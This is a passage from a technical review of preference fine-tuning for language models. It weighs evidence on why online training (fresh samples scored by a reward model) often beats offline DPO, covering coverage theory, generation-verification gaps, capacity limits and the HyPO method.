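Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that fresh samples help when the starting model rarely produces the best responses. Tang and colleagues did not examine when fresh samples should matter most.

One experiment tested the effect of fresh samples using artificial preferences about length, for which the true reward is known. PPO optimised a reward model trained on labelled pairs. The policy generated 64 to 256 responses at a time and each update used 64, so with larger batches many updates used samples from an older policy.

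In one task, the labels favoured the shorter response, so an empty response was ideal. The SFT model rarely wrote anything that short, and fresher samples gave shorter responses in fewer updates. In another task, the labels favoured responses near the dataset's average length, which the SFT model already wrote often, and the age of the samples made no clear difference. A third task again favoured short responses but used training pairs unlike the SFT model's writing. Fresher samples helped there too, and the gaps in proxy reward were larger than in the first task.

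A policy that usually writes 200 words can't jump to 20, but some of its samples have 170. Rewarding those makes 150-word samples more common, and repeating the process shortens the responses further. A fixed dataset offers only the lengths it already contains. This example is easier for the reward model than most, though, because "shorter is better" is a simple rule that holds even at lengths the model has never seen, and few real preferences generalize that well.

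Tajwar and colleagues found the same benefit with more realistic preferences on AlpacaFarm, a simulated benchmark of human feedback, using a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy and two algorithms simpler than PPO. They also note that people tend to prefer longer responses than models typically write, so fresh samples would help on many real tasks. Their condition might also explain the Chat Arena exception if the SFT model there already wrote good answers often enough to learn from, but nobody has tested that.

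Theoretical work has since put a size on the advantage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) studies a simplified policy whose best parameters lie within a distance $R$ of the starting point. Coverage, written $C$, measures how badly the starting policy's samples represent the best policy, and larger values are worse. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best parameters, leaving out constants and minor factors, the two approaches need this many labelled pairs:

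$$n_{\text{offline}} \gtrsim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{online}} \approx \max\!\Big(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C \ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\Big)$$

With $R = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $C = 22{,}000$, offline training needs about 2.2 million pairs and online training about 100,000. Poor coverage increases the data the online learner needs only in its early rounds, because each update brings its samples closer to the best policy's and makes the next batch more informative. By the same rough count, it needs about five rounds of sampling. Another proof shows that two rounds can be enough when half the samples come from a specially designed fixed set.

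Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, reach a related result for DPO. In their idealised model, a response that never appears in the data gets no update, so if the policy starts out giving a bad response too high a probability and the data omits that response, training doesn't correct it. Real language models share parameters across responses, however, and Kim and colleagues observed that training on one response also raised the probability of a similar one.

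### Fresh samples with a poor scorer

Both theories assume that the labels on new responses come from the true preferences, but real online training has only a learned scorer. Tang and colleagues' experiments show that good labels on stale responses are not enough to produce the gain. Every online run in their comparison had a reasonably good scorer, so they did not test whether fresh responses help without one.

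In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that answers questions about images, on its own responses. The starting model averaged 81.1 on three benchmarks. Training lowered the average to 75.8 when a coarse filter based on outcomes chose the pairs, but raised it to 82.7 when a judge scored each response against a checklist written for that question.

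Training on fresh samples with a coarse scorer therefore left the model worse than no preference training did. The 6.9-point gap between the two versions is far larger than the gain that fresh samples usually give online over offline training on broad averages. Some of the gap may come from how Yu and colleagues selected pairs, since their checklist method also required a minimum score difference and limited how often each response could appear. Even so, using the policy's own samples did not prevent bad scores from harming the model.

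### Replications and dissent

Most work from 2025 finds that online training beats offline training, but the explanations differ. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) reports that online and mixed methods clearly outperformed offline ones on three chat benchmarks. Its method generates new responses only for prompts where they are predicted to help, and it beat both PPO and online DPO with 58% of the usual number of samples. The paper compares complete training methods, so it is weaker evidence about why online training wins than Tang and colleagues' tests.

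Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, ran a cleaner comparison on Llama 3 8B. They trained the policy either online, on its own fresh responses, or offline, on a fixed set of responses from other models. Both runs used the same prompts, the same number of examples and the same reward model to label the responses. Online training achieved win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as offline training, which confirms the advantage of fresh samples in a model ten times the size of those in Tang and colleagues' main experiments.

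They then removed the advantage without any fresh samples by changing the loss in two ways. They regularly replaced the reference model, which is normally frozen, with the policy from the previous step, and they limited the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each token to between 0.22 and 4.48. With both changes, training on the fixed data matched online training, and most of the improvement came from replacing the reference. The results still depended on the data, which resembles what Tang and colleagues found. The quarter of the data that was least likely under the starting model gave much worse results than the rest.

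This finding seriously challenges the view that only fresh samples can produce the gain. Together with the Best-of-2 result, it suggests that much of the harm from stale data comes from the losses usually paired with them. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) offers the compatible hypothesis that the penalty built into DPO-type losses works properly only on samples from the policy, so an offline policy that drifts away can shift probability towards unlabelled responses.

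Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) question whether a policy's own samples are always the better choice. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, they trained several models with DPO, either on responses from UltraFeedback or on responses that each model generated before the round began. The same reward model labelled both sets of responses. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

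| Model | Before | After UltraFeedback responses | After own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Zephyr 7B, after one round on UltraFeedback | 20.8 | 23.8 | 33.3 |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 |

Llama 3 gained three times as much from its own responses as from UltraFeedback. Zephyr at first gained less than half as much from its own responses as from UltraFeedback, but after one round on UltraFeedback, it gained more from its own. Sun and colleagues conclude that a weak model first needs varied examples from elsewhere, and benefits from its own responses only once some of them are good. Variety seems to matter more than quality at that first stage. Zephyr gained 12.7 points from UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many models, but only 5.4 from better responses that all came from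 Llama 3. This is consistent with Tang and colleagues' finding that training on pairs from a single strong policy failed.

The benefit of fresh samples also depends on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) compared training Llama 3.1 8B on its own responses and on UltraFeedback responses, with the same DPO loss and scorer. Relative to UltraFeedback responses, the model's own responses raised its win rate by 5.7 points on maths prompts and 7.0 on coding, but lowered it by 2.9 on creative writing and 3.3 on recommendations. Overall the two sources were almost equal, at 27.3 and 27.9, and an even mixture reached 29.4. *AIR* (2025) also found an advantage for mixing. Pairs that combined one of the model's own responses with an outside response beat pairs of outside responses by 1.4 points and pairs of the model's own responses by 2.6.

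The dissenting studies made a somewhat different comparison from Tang and colleagues. They compared a model's own responses, generated in one or two batches, with those of other, often stronger models. Tang and colleagues' offline data already resembled the starting model's writing, so the gap they found came from continuing to sample as the policy changed. A single batch of a model's own responses can be less useful than outside data even if continuous sampling helps. In the experiments in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, online DPO kept improving from round to round and outperformed offline DPO.

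## The case that the separately trained reward model produces the gain

A policy can train on fresh samples only after a scorer labels them, so the online runs of Tang and colleagues don't show how much of the gain comes from the scorer. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) attribute most of the gain to the reward model. They argue that a reward model is easier to learn from preference pairs than a policy is, and that sampling is just the most convenient way to turn a good reward model into a good policy.

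### An information puzzle

Their starting point is the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. Let $H$ stand for what people prefer, $D$ for the preference pairs, and $r$ for a reward model trained on those pairs. The training process has no access to $H$ except through $D$, so

$$I(H; r) \le I(H; D)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Training the reward model can lose information about people's preferences but can't add any. The same goes for sampling and labelling fresh responses, which draw only on the pairs and the starting checkpoint. Offline DPO has both.

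The usual arguments for online learning don't obviously apply to text generation either. Practice can teach a robot to recover from its own mistakes, but a model writing a summary can't take back a word. Practice also teaches a robot how the physical world responds to its actions, which a language model doesn't need to learn because adding a token to a text always gives the same longer text. Anyone with the reward model and unlimited computing power could therefore work out the best policy without drawing any samples.

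### When both routes reach the same policy

Swamy and colleagues turn the puzzle into a theorem. Any policy can double as a reward model that scores a response by its log-probability:

$$r_\pi(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This is the implicit reward with $\beta = 1$ and no reference model. The theorem assumes that the available reward models and the available policies can express exactly the same scores, and that every stage of training finds its true optimum. In the simplest version, a bonus for entropy (randomness in the policy's output) replaces the KL penalty. The two routes then return the same policy, and the proof is short:

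1. Both routes minimise the Bradley-Terry loss on the same pairs, over the same set of scoring functions. They therefore find the same function, so $\hat r(x,y) = \log \hat\pi(y \mid x)$, where $\hat\pi$ is the policy from offline training.
2. The best policy for $\hat r$ with an entropy bonus gives each response a probability proportional to $\exp(\hat r(x,y))$.
3. Since $\exp(\log \hat\pi) = \hat\pi$, and these probabilities already sum to one, reinforcement learning just returns the policy that offline training had found.

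Suppose the bread question had only two possible answers and 73% of raters preferred the starch one. The best-fitting reward gap is 1.0, because $\sigma(1.0) \approx 0.73$, and the best policy for that gap gives the starch answer with probability $e/(e+1) \approx 0.73$. Offline training fits the log-odds of the two answers directly and also arrives at 1.0, so it gives the starch answer with the same probability.

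A second version of the theorem restores the reference model, which makes the offline method DPO. It also requires that the available policies include the ideal DPO solution. Rafailov and colleagues had already shown that the two methods can agree in an idealised setting. Under this theorem, they agree for any set of pairs, however small or unrepresentative, so a shortage of data can't make their results differ while the other assumptions hold.

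SPIN treats a human-written response as chosen and the policy's own sample as rejected. Swamy and colleagues also prove that, with a linear loss, its average update is identical to that of ordinary SFT, because the samples only help to estimate the sum of the policy's probabilities, which is always one.

### A gap where the theorem predicts none

These assumptions are close to ordinary practice, since a reward model is usually the policy's own network with one layer changed. Swamy and colleagues designed an experiment to match the assumptions as closely as they could. They used Pythia models from 2023, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, as policies to summarise forum posts in at most 53 tokens.

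Both arms started from the same SFT checkpoint and the same 92,900 preference pairs. The offline arm ran DPO on the pairs. The online arm trained a reward model on them, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the starting policy, and ran DPO with the highest-scoring summary as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. DPO used only this ranking, so the size of the reward model's scores could not affect the result. Both arms used the same number of steps, learning rate, batch size and $\beta$.

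GPT-4o then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones on 600 prompts. The revised version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates, averaged over three seeds:

| Policy | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO from the SFT model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO policy | 59.3 | 59.4 |

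Online DPO from the SFT model beat offline DPO by 6.4 points at the smaller size and 5.9 at the larger one. With 600 prompts, a single win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so one pair of runs would give only modest evidence. Using three seeds and two model sizes makes the evidence fairly solid.

In the March 2025 version of the paper, Swamy and colleagues trained both arms on smaller and smaller fractions of the data and found that online DPO stayed roughly 10 to 12 points ahead throughout. That doesn't fit the 6-point gap on the full dataset in the table, and the revised version omits the test, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

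In the last row of the table, a finished DPO policy gained 9.6 points at 1.4B and 4.5 at 2.8B from a round of online DPO. The round used no new human labels, and its reward model was trained on the same pairs as the policy. A second offline pass with the same number of steps added only 2.5 points at 1.4B.

Swamy and colleagues also checked that the online round wasn't just exploiting GPT-4o's preferences. They scored the policies on a theoretical objective that combines fit to the preference data with a KL penalty, and the online round improved that too. But offline DPO optimises nearly the same objective, so part of its shortfall may come from imperfect optimisation, which the theorem's assumptions rule out. They reply that optimisation is equally imperfect in both arms, but an equal training budget doesn't guarantee an equal distance from the optimum.

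The arms also differed in some details. The online arm sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which makes the model pick its most likely words almost every time, and multiplied the model's logits (the raw scores behind its token probabilities) by ten during training to match. This scaling makes the same change in the network's weights move the implicit reward much further, so an equal $\beta$ and learning rate don't have quite the same effect in the two arms. Evaluation used a temperature of 0.01, close to the conditions of online training.

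The online round after DPO also used the DPO policy as its reference model, whereas the second offline pass kept the SFT model. Liu and colleagues found that refreshing the reference can recover most of the online advantage by itself, so some of the 9.6 points may come from the change of reference.

### The explanations they reject

Tang and colleagues concluded that a policy benefits from training on its own samples. Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't explain how samples without new information could help. But their objection would equally rule out any benefit from a reward model. Information theory limits what a learner could extract with unlimited computation, and a real training run extracts far less. Computing the best policy without samples is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{249}$ possible texts of 53 tokens.

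Another possible explanation is regularisation, since the penalty built into DPO may work properly only on the policy's own samples. Swamy and colleagues accept this as a contributing cause but doubt that it explains the whole gap, because adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO doesn't fully close it and because SimPO does well on several benchmarks without a reference model. They add that both arms of their own experiment used the same regulariser. This point is weak because the DPO loss restrains the policy only through the responses it trains on, which were the dataset's summaries in the offline arm and the starting policy's own in the online arm. The same formula could easily work better in the online arm, as the regularisation explanation predicts.

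Xu and colleagues suggested that online training faces an easier optimisation problem. Their explanation does not carry over directly, because they compared DPO with PPO, whereas here both arms minimised the same loss on the same number of pairs. Redundant samples might still make optimisation easier, just as filling in extra squares makes a Sudoku easier to solve even when the given squares already determine the answer.

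If the policy was short of redundant examples, adding more should improve it further. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tested this by adding prompts from the SFT dataset, which nearly tripled the online training data, and using the reward model to label the policy's summaries for those prompts too. The win rate rose from 56.1% to 56.6% for the 1.4B model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the 2.8B model. These small gains count against the idea, but they are weaker evidence about the first batch of samples, which could already have provided most of the available help.

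The last proposed explanation is that reward models can use a broader range of data than policies can. The best public reward models do train on broad data, but both arms of this comparison used the same pairs. The online round still helped when Swamy and colleagues replaced those pairs with a narrower set drawn from the SFT model alone.

### Judging is simpler than writing

Their own explanation concerns tasks with a generation-verification gap, meaning tasks on which it is easier to recognise a good answer than to produce one. A completed Sudoku takes a minute to check and perhaps an hour to solve. The argument runs as follows:

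1. The rule that separates good responses from bad ones is simpler than the policy that produces good ones.
2. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when the network is large enough to represent both.
3. The preference pairs are therefore enough to learn a fairly good reward model, though not enough to learn an equally good policy directly.
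4. Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that is optimal for this simple reward model. This rules out most policies, including many that fit the preference pairs equally well.
5. Offline DPO has no such filter and must choose among all policies with the same limited data.

Swamy and colleagues illustrate the difference with a maze. A reward model only has to check that a path reached the exit without crossing a wall, which it may learn from a few good paths compared with bad ones. A policy has to choose the right direction in every cell, so its training data must include information about every cell.

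DPO can't avoid the difficulty by treating its policy as a reward model. A policy's probability for the next word depends on how well every possible continuation would turn out, so learning a good policy requires solving the planning problem. Taking a logarithm is enough to convert a policy into a reward, but getting a policy from a reward requires reinforcement learning. Although policies and rewards match one to one, as the theorem requires, a policy can still be far harder to learn than a reward.

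The theorem is still valid, but its conclusion does not apply here. Swamy and colleagues also prove that offline training would match the two-stage route if it considered only policies that are optimal for simple reward models, provided that the model can represent all of those policies. Fresh samples are therefore unnecessary in principle, but nobody has found a practical way to impose this restriction without them. In the version published at ICLR, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) describe the benefit of the two-stage route as needing fewer preference pairs to reach the same quality.

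The hypothesis is hard to test directly because nobody has measured the complexity of these reward models and policies. Swamy and colleagues report that reward models much smaller than the policy are about as good at picking summaries as larger ones, which is indirect evidence that judging summaries is easy.

The hypothesis also implies that the online advantage should vanish once there are enough preference pairs to learn the policy directly. In the March 2025 test, the gap showed no sign of shrinking with more data, and the paper infers that the dataset is still far too small. That may well be right, but the test gives the hypothesis little support, because either a shrinking or a constant gap would fit it.

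### Two tasks where the advantage disappears

If online training helps because judging is easier than writing, it should stop helping when judging is no easier. Swamy and colleagues created this condition in two experiments, one that made the writing easier and one that made the judging harder.

To make the writing easier, they asked for two-word summaries. A single-token response would require no planning. The policy would just be the rewards of the possible tokens, rescaled into probabilities, so neither the policy nor the reward model would be harder to learn than the other. Two-word summaries are close to this case. GPT-4o wrote the pairs of summaries, labelled them, wrote the reference summaries and judged the results, this time on 6,000 prompts.

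Another experiment made the judging harder by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written reference appear in the summary in the same order. Each preference pair consisted of the highest- and lowest-scoring of 25 summaries sampled from the SFT model for the same post. The reward model never sees the reference, so to predict the scores perfectly it would need to memorize the reference for every post, and a policy that had memorized the references could simply reproduce them.

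In both tasks they trained a policy with offline DPO and then gave it a round of online DPO. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports these results for the 1.4B model, which stand here beside the ordinary task:

| Task | Offline DPO | After a round of online DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries (win rate) | 49.7 | 59.3 | +9.6 |
| Two-word summaries (win rate) | 21.9 | 23.2 | +1.3 |
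| ROUGE-L as the reward (score from 0 to 1) | 0.354 | 0.352 | −0.002 |

The low starting point on two-word summaries doesn't explain the small gain. On a log-odds scale, which adjusts for the starting point, the gain is only a fifth of the gain on ordinary summaries. On ROUGE-L, a second pass of offline DPO reached 0.358, so the policy apparently still had some room to improve.

These are the study's most valuable results because PPO's advantage disappeared even though the procedure for drawing and ranking fresh samples stayed the same. Fresh samples are therefore not enough by themselves to produce the advantage, and anyone who credits them has to explain why it disappeared here.

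### What else differed in those tasks

Someone who credited the whole advantage to fresh samples would also expect a small gain on the two-word summaries. At a temperature of 0.1, many of the 25 samples for a post are probably identical or nearly identical, and a policy learns very little from a pair of almost identical summaries. Outputs this short also give the policy less room to drift from the responses in the dataset.

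On the ROUGE-L task, the offline policy had already trained on samples from the SFT model, so there was less mismatch for fresh samples to reduce. This can't be the full explanation, because the online round helped in the test with the narrower dataset, which also came from the SFT model.

A more serious problem is that a reward model without access to the reference summary probably predicts ROUGE-L badly. Fresh samples with bad labels should fail under any theory, as they did when Yu and colleagues used a coarse filter. Swamy and colleagues could answer that the labels are bad because the reward is complicated, which is their point, but the experiment can't distinguish a complicated reward from a poor scorer. The reward model's accuracy on each task would help separate the two, but they report how well reward models fit held-out pairs only for ordinary summaries.

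A simpler limitation of the main comparison is that it changes the scorer and the samples together. It goes from offline DPO straight to DPO on one fresh batch, without testing DPO on the original responses scored by a reward model. Without that test, the 6-point gap could come from a better scorer, better-matched samples, or both. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* justifies using the DPO loss partly by saying there is no clear way to use a reward model offline, but relabelling the dataset's pairs and Distill DPO are two ways to do so.

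Despite its name, the online arm drew all its samples from the starting policy before training began, to save computing time. Its advantage therefore can't come from keeping the samples up to date as the policy changes, the effect that Tang and colleagues isolated by shuffling an online run. It could still come from starting with responses that resemble the policy's own, since the original summaries came from many different models. The shuffled run also limits the case for the reward model, because it kept the reward model's labels.

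### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, attack a premise of the argument. Explicit reward models usually rank responses better than implicit rewards do, and Swamy and colleagues take this as a sign that an implicit reward has to learn the harder job of writing. Razin and colleagues prove that it doesn't. An implicit reward can separate every correct response from every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while the policy's chance of writing a correct response obeys

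$$\pi(\text{correct} \mid x) \le \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct} \mid x)\, e^{\delta/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin of 0.5, the factor is $e^5 \approx 148$. If the reference model produces a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, a policy can rank answers perfectly and still produce a correct one less than once in a billion attempts.

Razin and colleagues confirmed this on the problem of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a route is easy, but no known method finds one efficiently in every network. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from Pythia-1B to tell valid routes from invalid ones. On new networks, the explicit model was right 98.0% of the time and the implicit one 99.3%, though the implicit model's policy generated no valid routes.

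This undermines the claim that implicit rewards rank badly because they must learn to generate, but it is weaker evidence against the claim about policies. Swamy and colleagues warn that preference pairs can teach a network to judge responses without teaching it to write them, and a policy that fits the preference data almost perfectly but can't write one correct answer is an extreme case of this. Razin and colleagues measured how accurately the scorers rank responses but didn't train policies against them, so their experiments don't show which scorer leads to the better policy.

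One proposed explanation for the weakness of implicit rewards is that they are too sensitive to exact wording. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, which tends to be similar for responses with similar meanings. An implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of particular tokens, and raising the probability of one wording can lower the probability of a paraphrase.

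In a simple test, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer responses that agree with a statement over ones that disagree. Both types were perfect on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed perfect, while the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. On more realistic data, explicit models were again more accurate on paraphrases and translations, but implicit ones did as well or better when the subject changed, such as from general chat to maths or code.

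If this account is right, a separate reward model is still useful, for a reason unrelated to the task's difficulty. The account might also explain the ROUGE-L result, because sensitivity to wording should do little harm when the reward is for matching exact words. Nobody has tested that. The account explains less about two-word summaries, where paraphrases matter as much as usual.

Liu and colleagues found that online training outperformed offline training when both used the same reward model, so the reward model can't explain that gap. Changes to the loss closed the gap but improved online training only slightly, which suggests that they fixed a problem specific to offline training. This result supports Swamy and colleagues' claim that fresh samples are unnecessary in principle, but the fix had nothing to do with the simplicity of a reward model.

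*Aletheia* (2026) compared offline DPO with online GRPO for training models to judge code, using rewards from correctness checks rather than a learned reward model. GRPO led by 23.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by 6.7 points at 14 billion. The smaller DPO model did worse than random choice, partly because many of its verdicts were unreadable. The two methods differed in optimiser as well as samples, so either could have caused the lead that remained at 14 billion parameters.

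## The case that the answer depends on data coverage and model capacity

Fresh samples and a separate reward model may each matter only in some setups. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) start from the ideal case, in which DPO and the two-stage route (a reward model, then reinforcement learning) reach the same policy. They find that when one of the networks is too limited to represent the truth, either method can perform better, depending on which network is limited.

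### A policy with one dial

Their simplest example has three possible responses, two good ones with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0. Suppose the good ones are a formal answer and a casual answer, and the bad one is an awkward mixture. The policy is very crude. It has a single dial, $x$, and its probabilities are in the ratio

$$\pi(\text{formal}) : \pi(\text{mixture}) : \pi(\text{casual}) = e^{x/2} : 1 : e^{-x/2}$$

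At $x = 0$ the policy equals the reference and gives each response a third of the probability. Moving $x$ far from 0 in either direction nearly eliminates the mixture, but also one of the good answers. No value of $x$ produces both good answers while avoiding the mixture.

DPO gets unlimited comparisons here, with every pair equally common. Raters prefer both formal and casual responses to the mixture, and these two preferences push the dial equally hard in opposite directions. The dial therefore stays at zero for any reward size and any $\beta$.

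The reward model in this example has no such limit, so it learns the true rewards. Reinforcement learning then searches for the dial setting with the highest average reward after the KL penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best setting is about 20 in either direction.

| Policy | Formal | Mixture | Casual | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.67 |
| Two-stage route | nearly 100% | 0.005% | nearly 0% | 0.89 |
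| Ideal policy, which the dial can't reach | 50% | 0.002% | 50% | 0.96 |

DPO fails because it uses the policy as a reward model, and this policy can't score both extremes above the middle. Reinforcement learning only requires the policy to generate good responses, which it can do.

If the limits are swapped, so that the reward model is limited to the single adjustable parameter and the policy can represent anything, the same opposing pulls lead the reward model to give all three responses equal scores. Reinforcement learning then has nothing to optimise and returns the reference policy, at 0.67, while DPO reaches 0.96.

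### Which method wins in each case

Shi and colleagues work through every combination. They assume unlimited preference data that follow the Bradley-Terry model, and perfect optimisation.

| What the networks can represent | Result |
|---|---|
| The true reward and the ideal policy | DPO and the two-stage route tie |
| Only the true reward | The two-stage route never loses and can win, even against online DPO |
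| Only the ideal policy | DPO never loses and can win |
| Neither, with the same scoring functions available to both | DPO and the two-stage route tie, and online DPO can beat them |
| Neither, with one network more limited than the other | DPO or the two-stage route can win |

Online DPO wins in a version of the dial example with rewards of 24 for formal, 12 for casual and 0 for the mixture, $\beta = 1$, and a dial that stops at 4. Offline, the comparisons between casual and mixture keep the dial at about 1.5. When the policy generates its own pairs, casual answers become rarer as the dial turns, so those comparisons lose their influence and the dial reaches 4. The policy's value rises from about 15.6 to 20.3.

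But in this analysis online DPO gets true preference labels on its new responses, so the result doesn't directly apply to online runs like those of Swamy and colleagues, where a learned scorer labelled the samples.

Some of the other wins are also extremely small. In one example, a more flexible reward model leads to a worse final policy than DPO's, but only by about 0.000005, when DPO scores 0.89. The proofs establish which orderings are possible, but not how much they matter.

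Shi and colleagues consider two cases: only the reward model can represent its true target, or only the policy can. They think the first is more common, since a policy has to plan ahead and a reward model only scores finished text. The reward model could still be the one that falls short when it is much smaller than the policy, as in a 2022 OpenAI system they cite, which paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

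### Limited policies and uneven data

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) point out in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that the dial example is suspiciously symmetric. They keep the one-dial policy but use rewards of 3 for casual, 2 for formal and 1 for the mixture. If nearly all the comparisons are between formal and mixture, DPO turns the dial towards formal to fit them, which makes casual, the best answer, less likely. With $\beta = 1$, the average reward falls from 2.00 before training to 1.85 after, even with unlimited data and no labelling errors. If most comparisons were between formal and casual, DPO would turn the dial towards casual.

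The two-stage route avoids this fall as long as its reward model is accurate, because the starting policy is always one of the options.

Gopalan and colleagues also propose an offline fix, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number for each response to the DPO loss to account for the part of the reward that the policy can't express. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. The starting model scored 25.4%, DPO 27.1% and AuxDPO 39.3%. This suggests that limited capacity hurts DPO in real models, although part of such a large gain on a knowledge test may come from better-formatted answers. They didn't compare AuxDPO with PPO, so it is unclear how much of PPO's advantage limited capacity explains.

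### Learning a simple reward from few pairs

With limited data, the two-stage route can win even if both networks can represent the truth. Shi and colleagues prove this for a task in which the policy writes just two tokens. The reward for the first token is a weighted sum of $d$ features, of which only $k$ matter. A reward model can learn those few weights directly. A policy choosing the first token must also allow for the second one, so its target contains an extra term:

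$$\log \mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid y)}\big[\exp(s(y,\omega))\big]$$

Here $y$ is the first token, $\omega$ is the second, and $s$ is the second token's contribution to the reward divided by $\beta$. This term depends on the reference model's habits and can involve all $d$ features. The policy therefore has a complicated function to learn where the reward model has a simple one, though both have the same number of parameters. With $n$ preference pairs, and leaving out constants, their squared errors obey

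$$\text{reward model} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{k \log d}{n}}, \qquad \text{policy} \gtrsim \frac{d}{n}$$

For $d = 10{,}000$ and $k = 10$, the reward model's bound falls to 1 after about 92 pairs, while the policy's takes 10,000. But the reward model's bound shrinks more slowly than the policy's, and the two cross at about 1.1 million pairs, so the theorem guarantees the reward model an advantage only when there are fewer pairs than that.

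This is a concrete example of Swamy and colleagues' claim that a reward is easier to learn than a policy. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) had already compared the two approaches for linear rewards, with error bounds that depend on the size of each model. Shi and colleagues show that a gap can exist even when the two models are the same size.

Their assumptions are quite strong. Both learners are given the correct weights for the second token, and the reference model makes the policy's target complicated. The reward model also trains with a penalty for using many features, which the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss lacks. Applying the result to real reward models therefore means assuming that neural networks tend to learn simple functions even without such a penalty.

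### A response missing from the data

Real preference data also leave out most of the responses a policy could write. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, analyse this with the idea of coverage. If the pairs come from the reference model, the coverage of a policy $\pi$ is

$$C = \max_{y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

and a large value means that the policy often writes something the data rarely contain. Global coverage requires $C$ to be modest for every possible policy. Local coverage requires this only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

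Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model writes $y_1$ and $y_2$ half the time each, and $y_3$, which is gibberish, once in a million. Even 61,000 pairs would probably not include $y_3$. Raters like $y_1$ and $y_2$ equally, so the reference is already a good policy. Here is another policy that fits the data exactly as well, with $\beta = 0.1$:

| Response | Reference | Other policy | Implicit reward |
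|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 50% | 30% | −0.05 |
| $y_2$ | 50% | 30% | −0.05 |
| $y_3$ (absent from the data) | 0.0001% | 39% | +1.29 |

The margin between $y_1$ and $y_2$ is zero under both policies, so the DPO loss is identical even though the second policy writes gibberish 39% of the time. PPO would penalize the gibberish as soon as it sampled $y_3$. Each such sample would incur a KL penalty of about 1.3, which is more than the highest possible reward if scores ran from 0 to 1.

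Song and colleagues prove in general that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good policy, while the two-stage route needs only local coverage, provided that the reward model's scores are bounded. If scores stay between $-R$ and $R$, the final policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most $2R/\beta$. This bound is loose. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, it allows 20 nats, enough for the policy to differ greatly from the reference.

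DPO's loss permits the bad policy in the table, but Gopalan and colleagues object that training may not find it. Song and colleagues offer some evidence from simulations. With 500 unrelated responses, half of them absent from the data, DPO raised the average probability of the absent ones. With 100 responses described by 16 shared features, both DPO and reinforcement learning correctly raised the probability of the best response, which was also absent from the data. Gaps in the data therefore do less harm when the policy can generalise across them.

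Full coverage isn't enough either. Gopalan and colleagues' policy got worse even though the data included all three responses. Song and colleagues' guarantee for DPO assumes that the implicit reward fits the preferences well, which isn't possible with this one-parameter policy.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) also describes a practical difference between the methods. Both can produce a policy that favours the rejected response. In the two-stage method, developers can check for an overly strong KL penalty or an inaccurate reward model, but standard monitoring of DPO doesn't reveal the problem.

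### DPO with a KL penalty on fresh samples

If DPO's weakness is that it can't control KL on responses outside the data, adding that control should help. Song and colleagues call their method HyPO, for hybrid preference optimisation. Each update has four steps:

1. Take a batch of labelled pairs and compute the ordinary DPO loss.
2. Sample new responses from the current policy.
3. Estimate the KL divergence from the probabilities that the policy and the reference give those responses.
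4. Add the KL estimate to the loss, with a weight $\lambda$, and update the policy.

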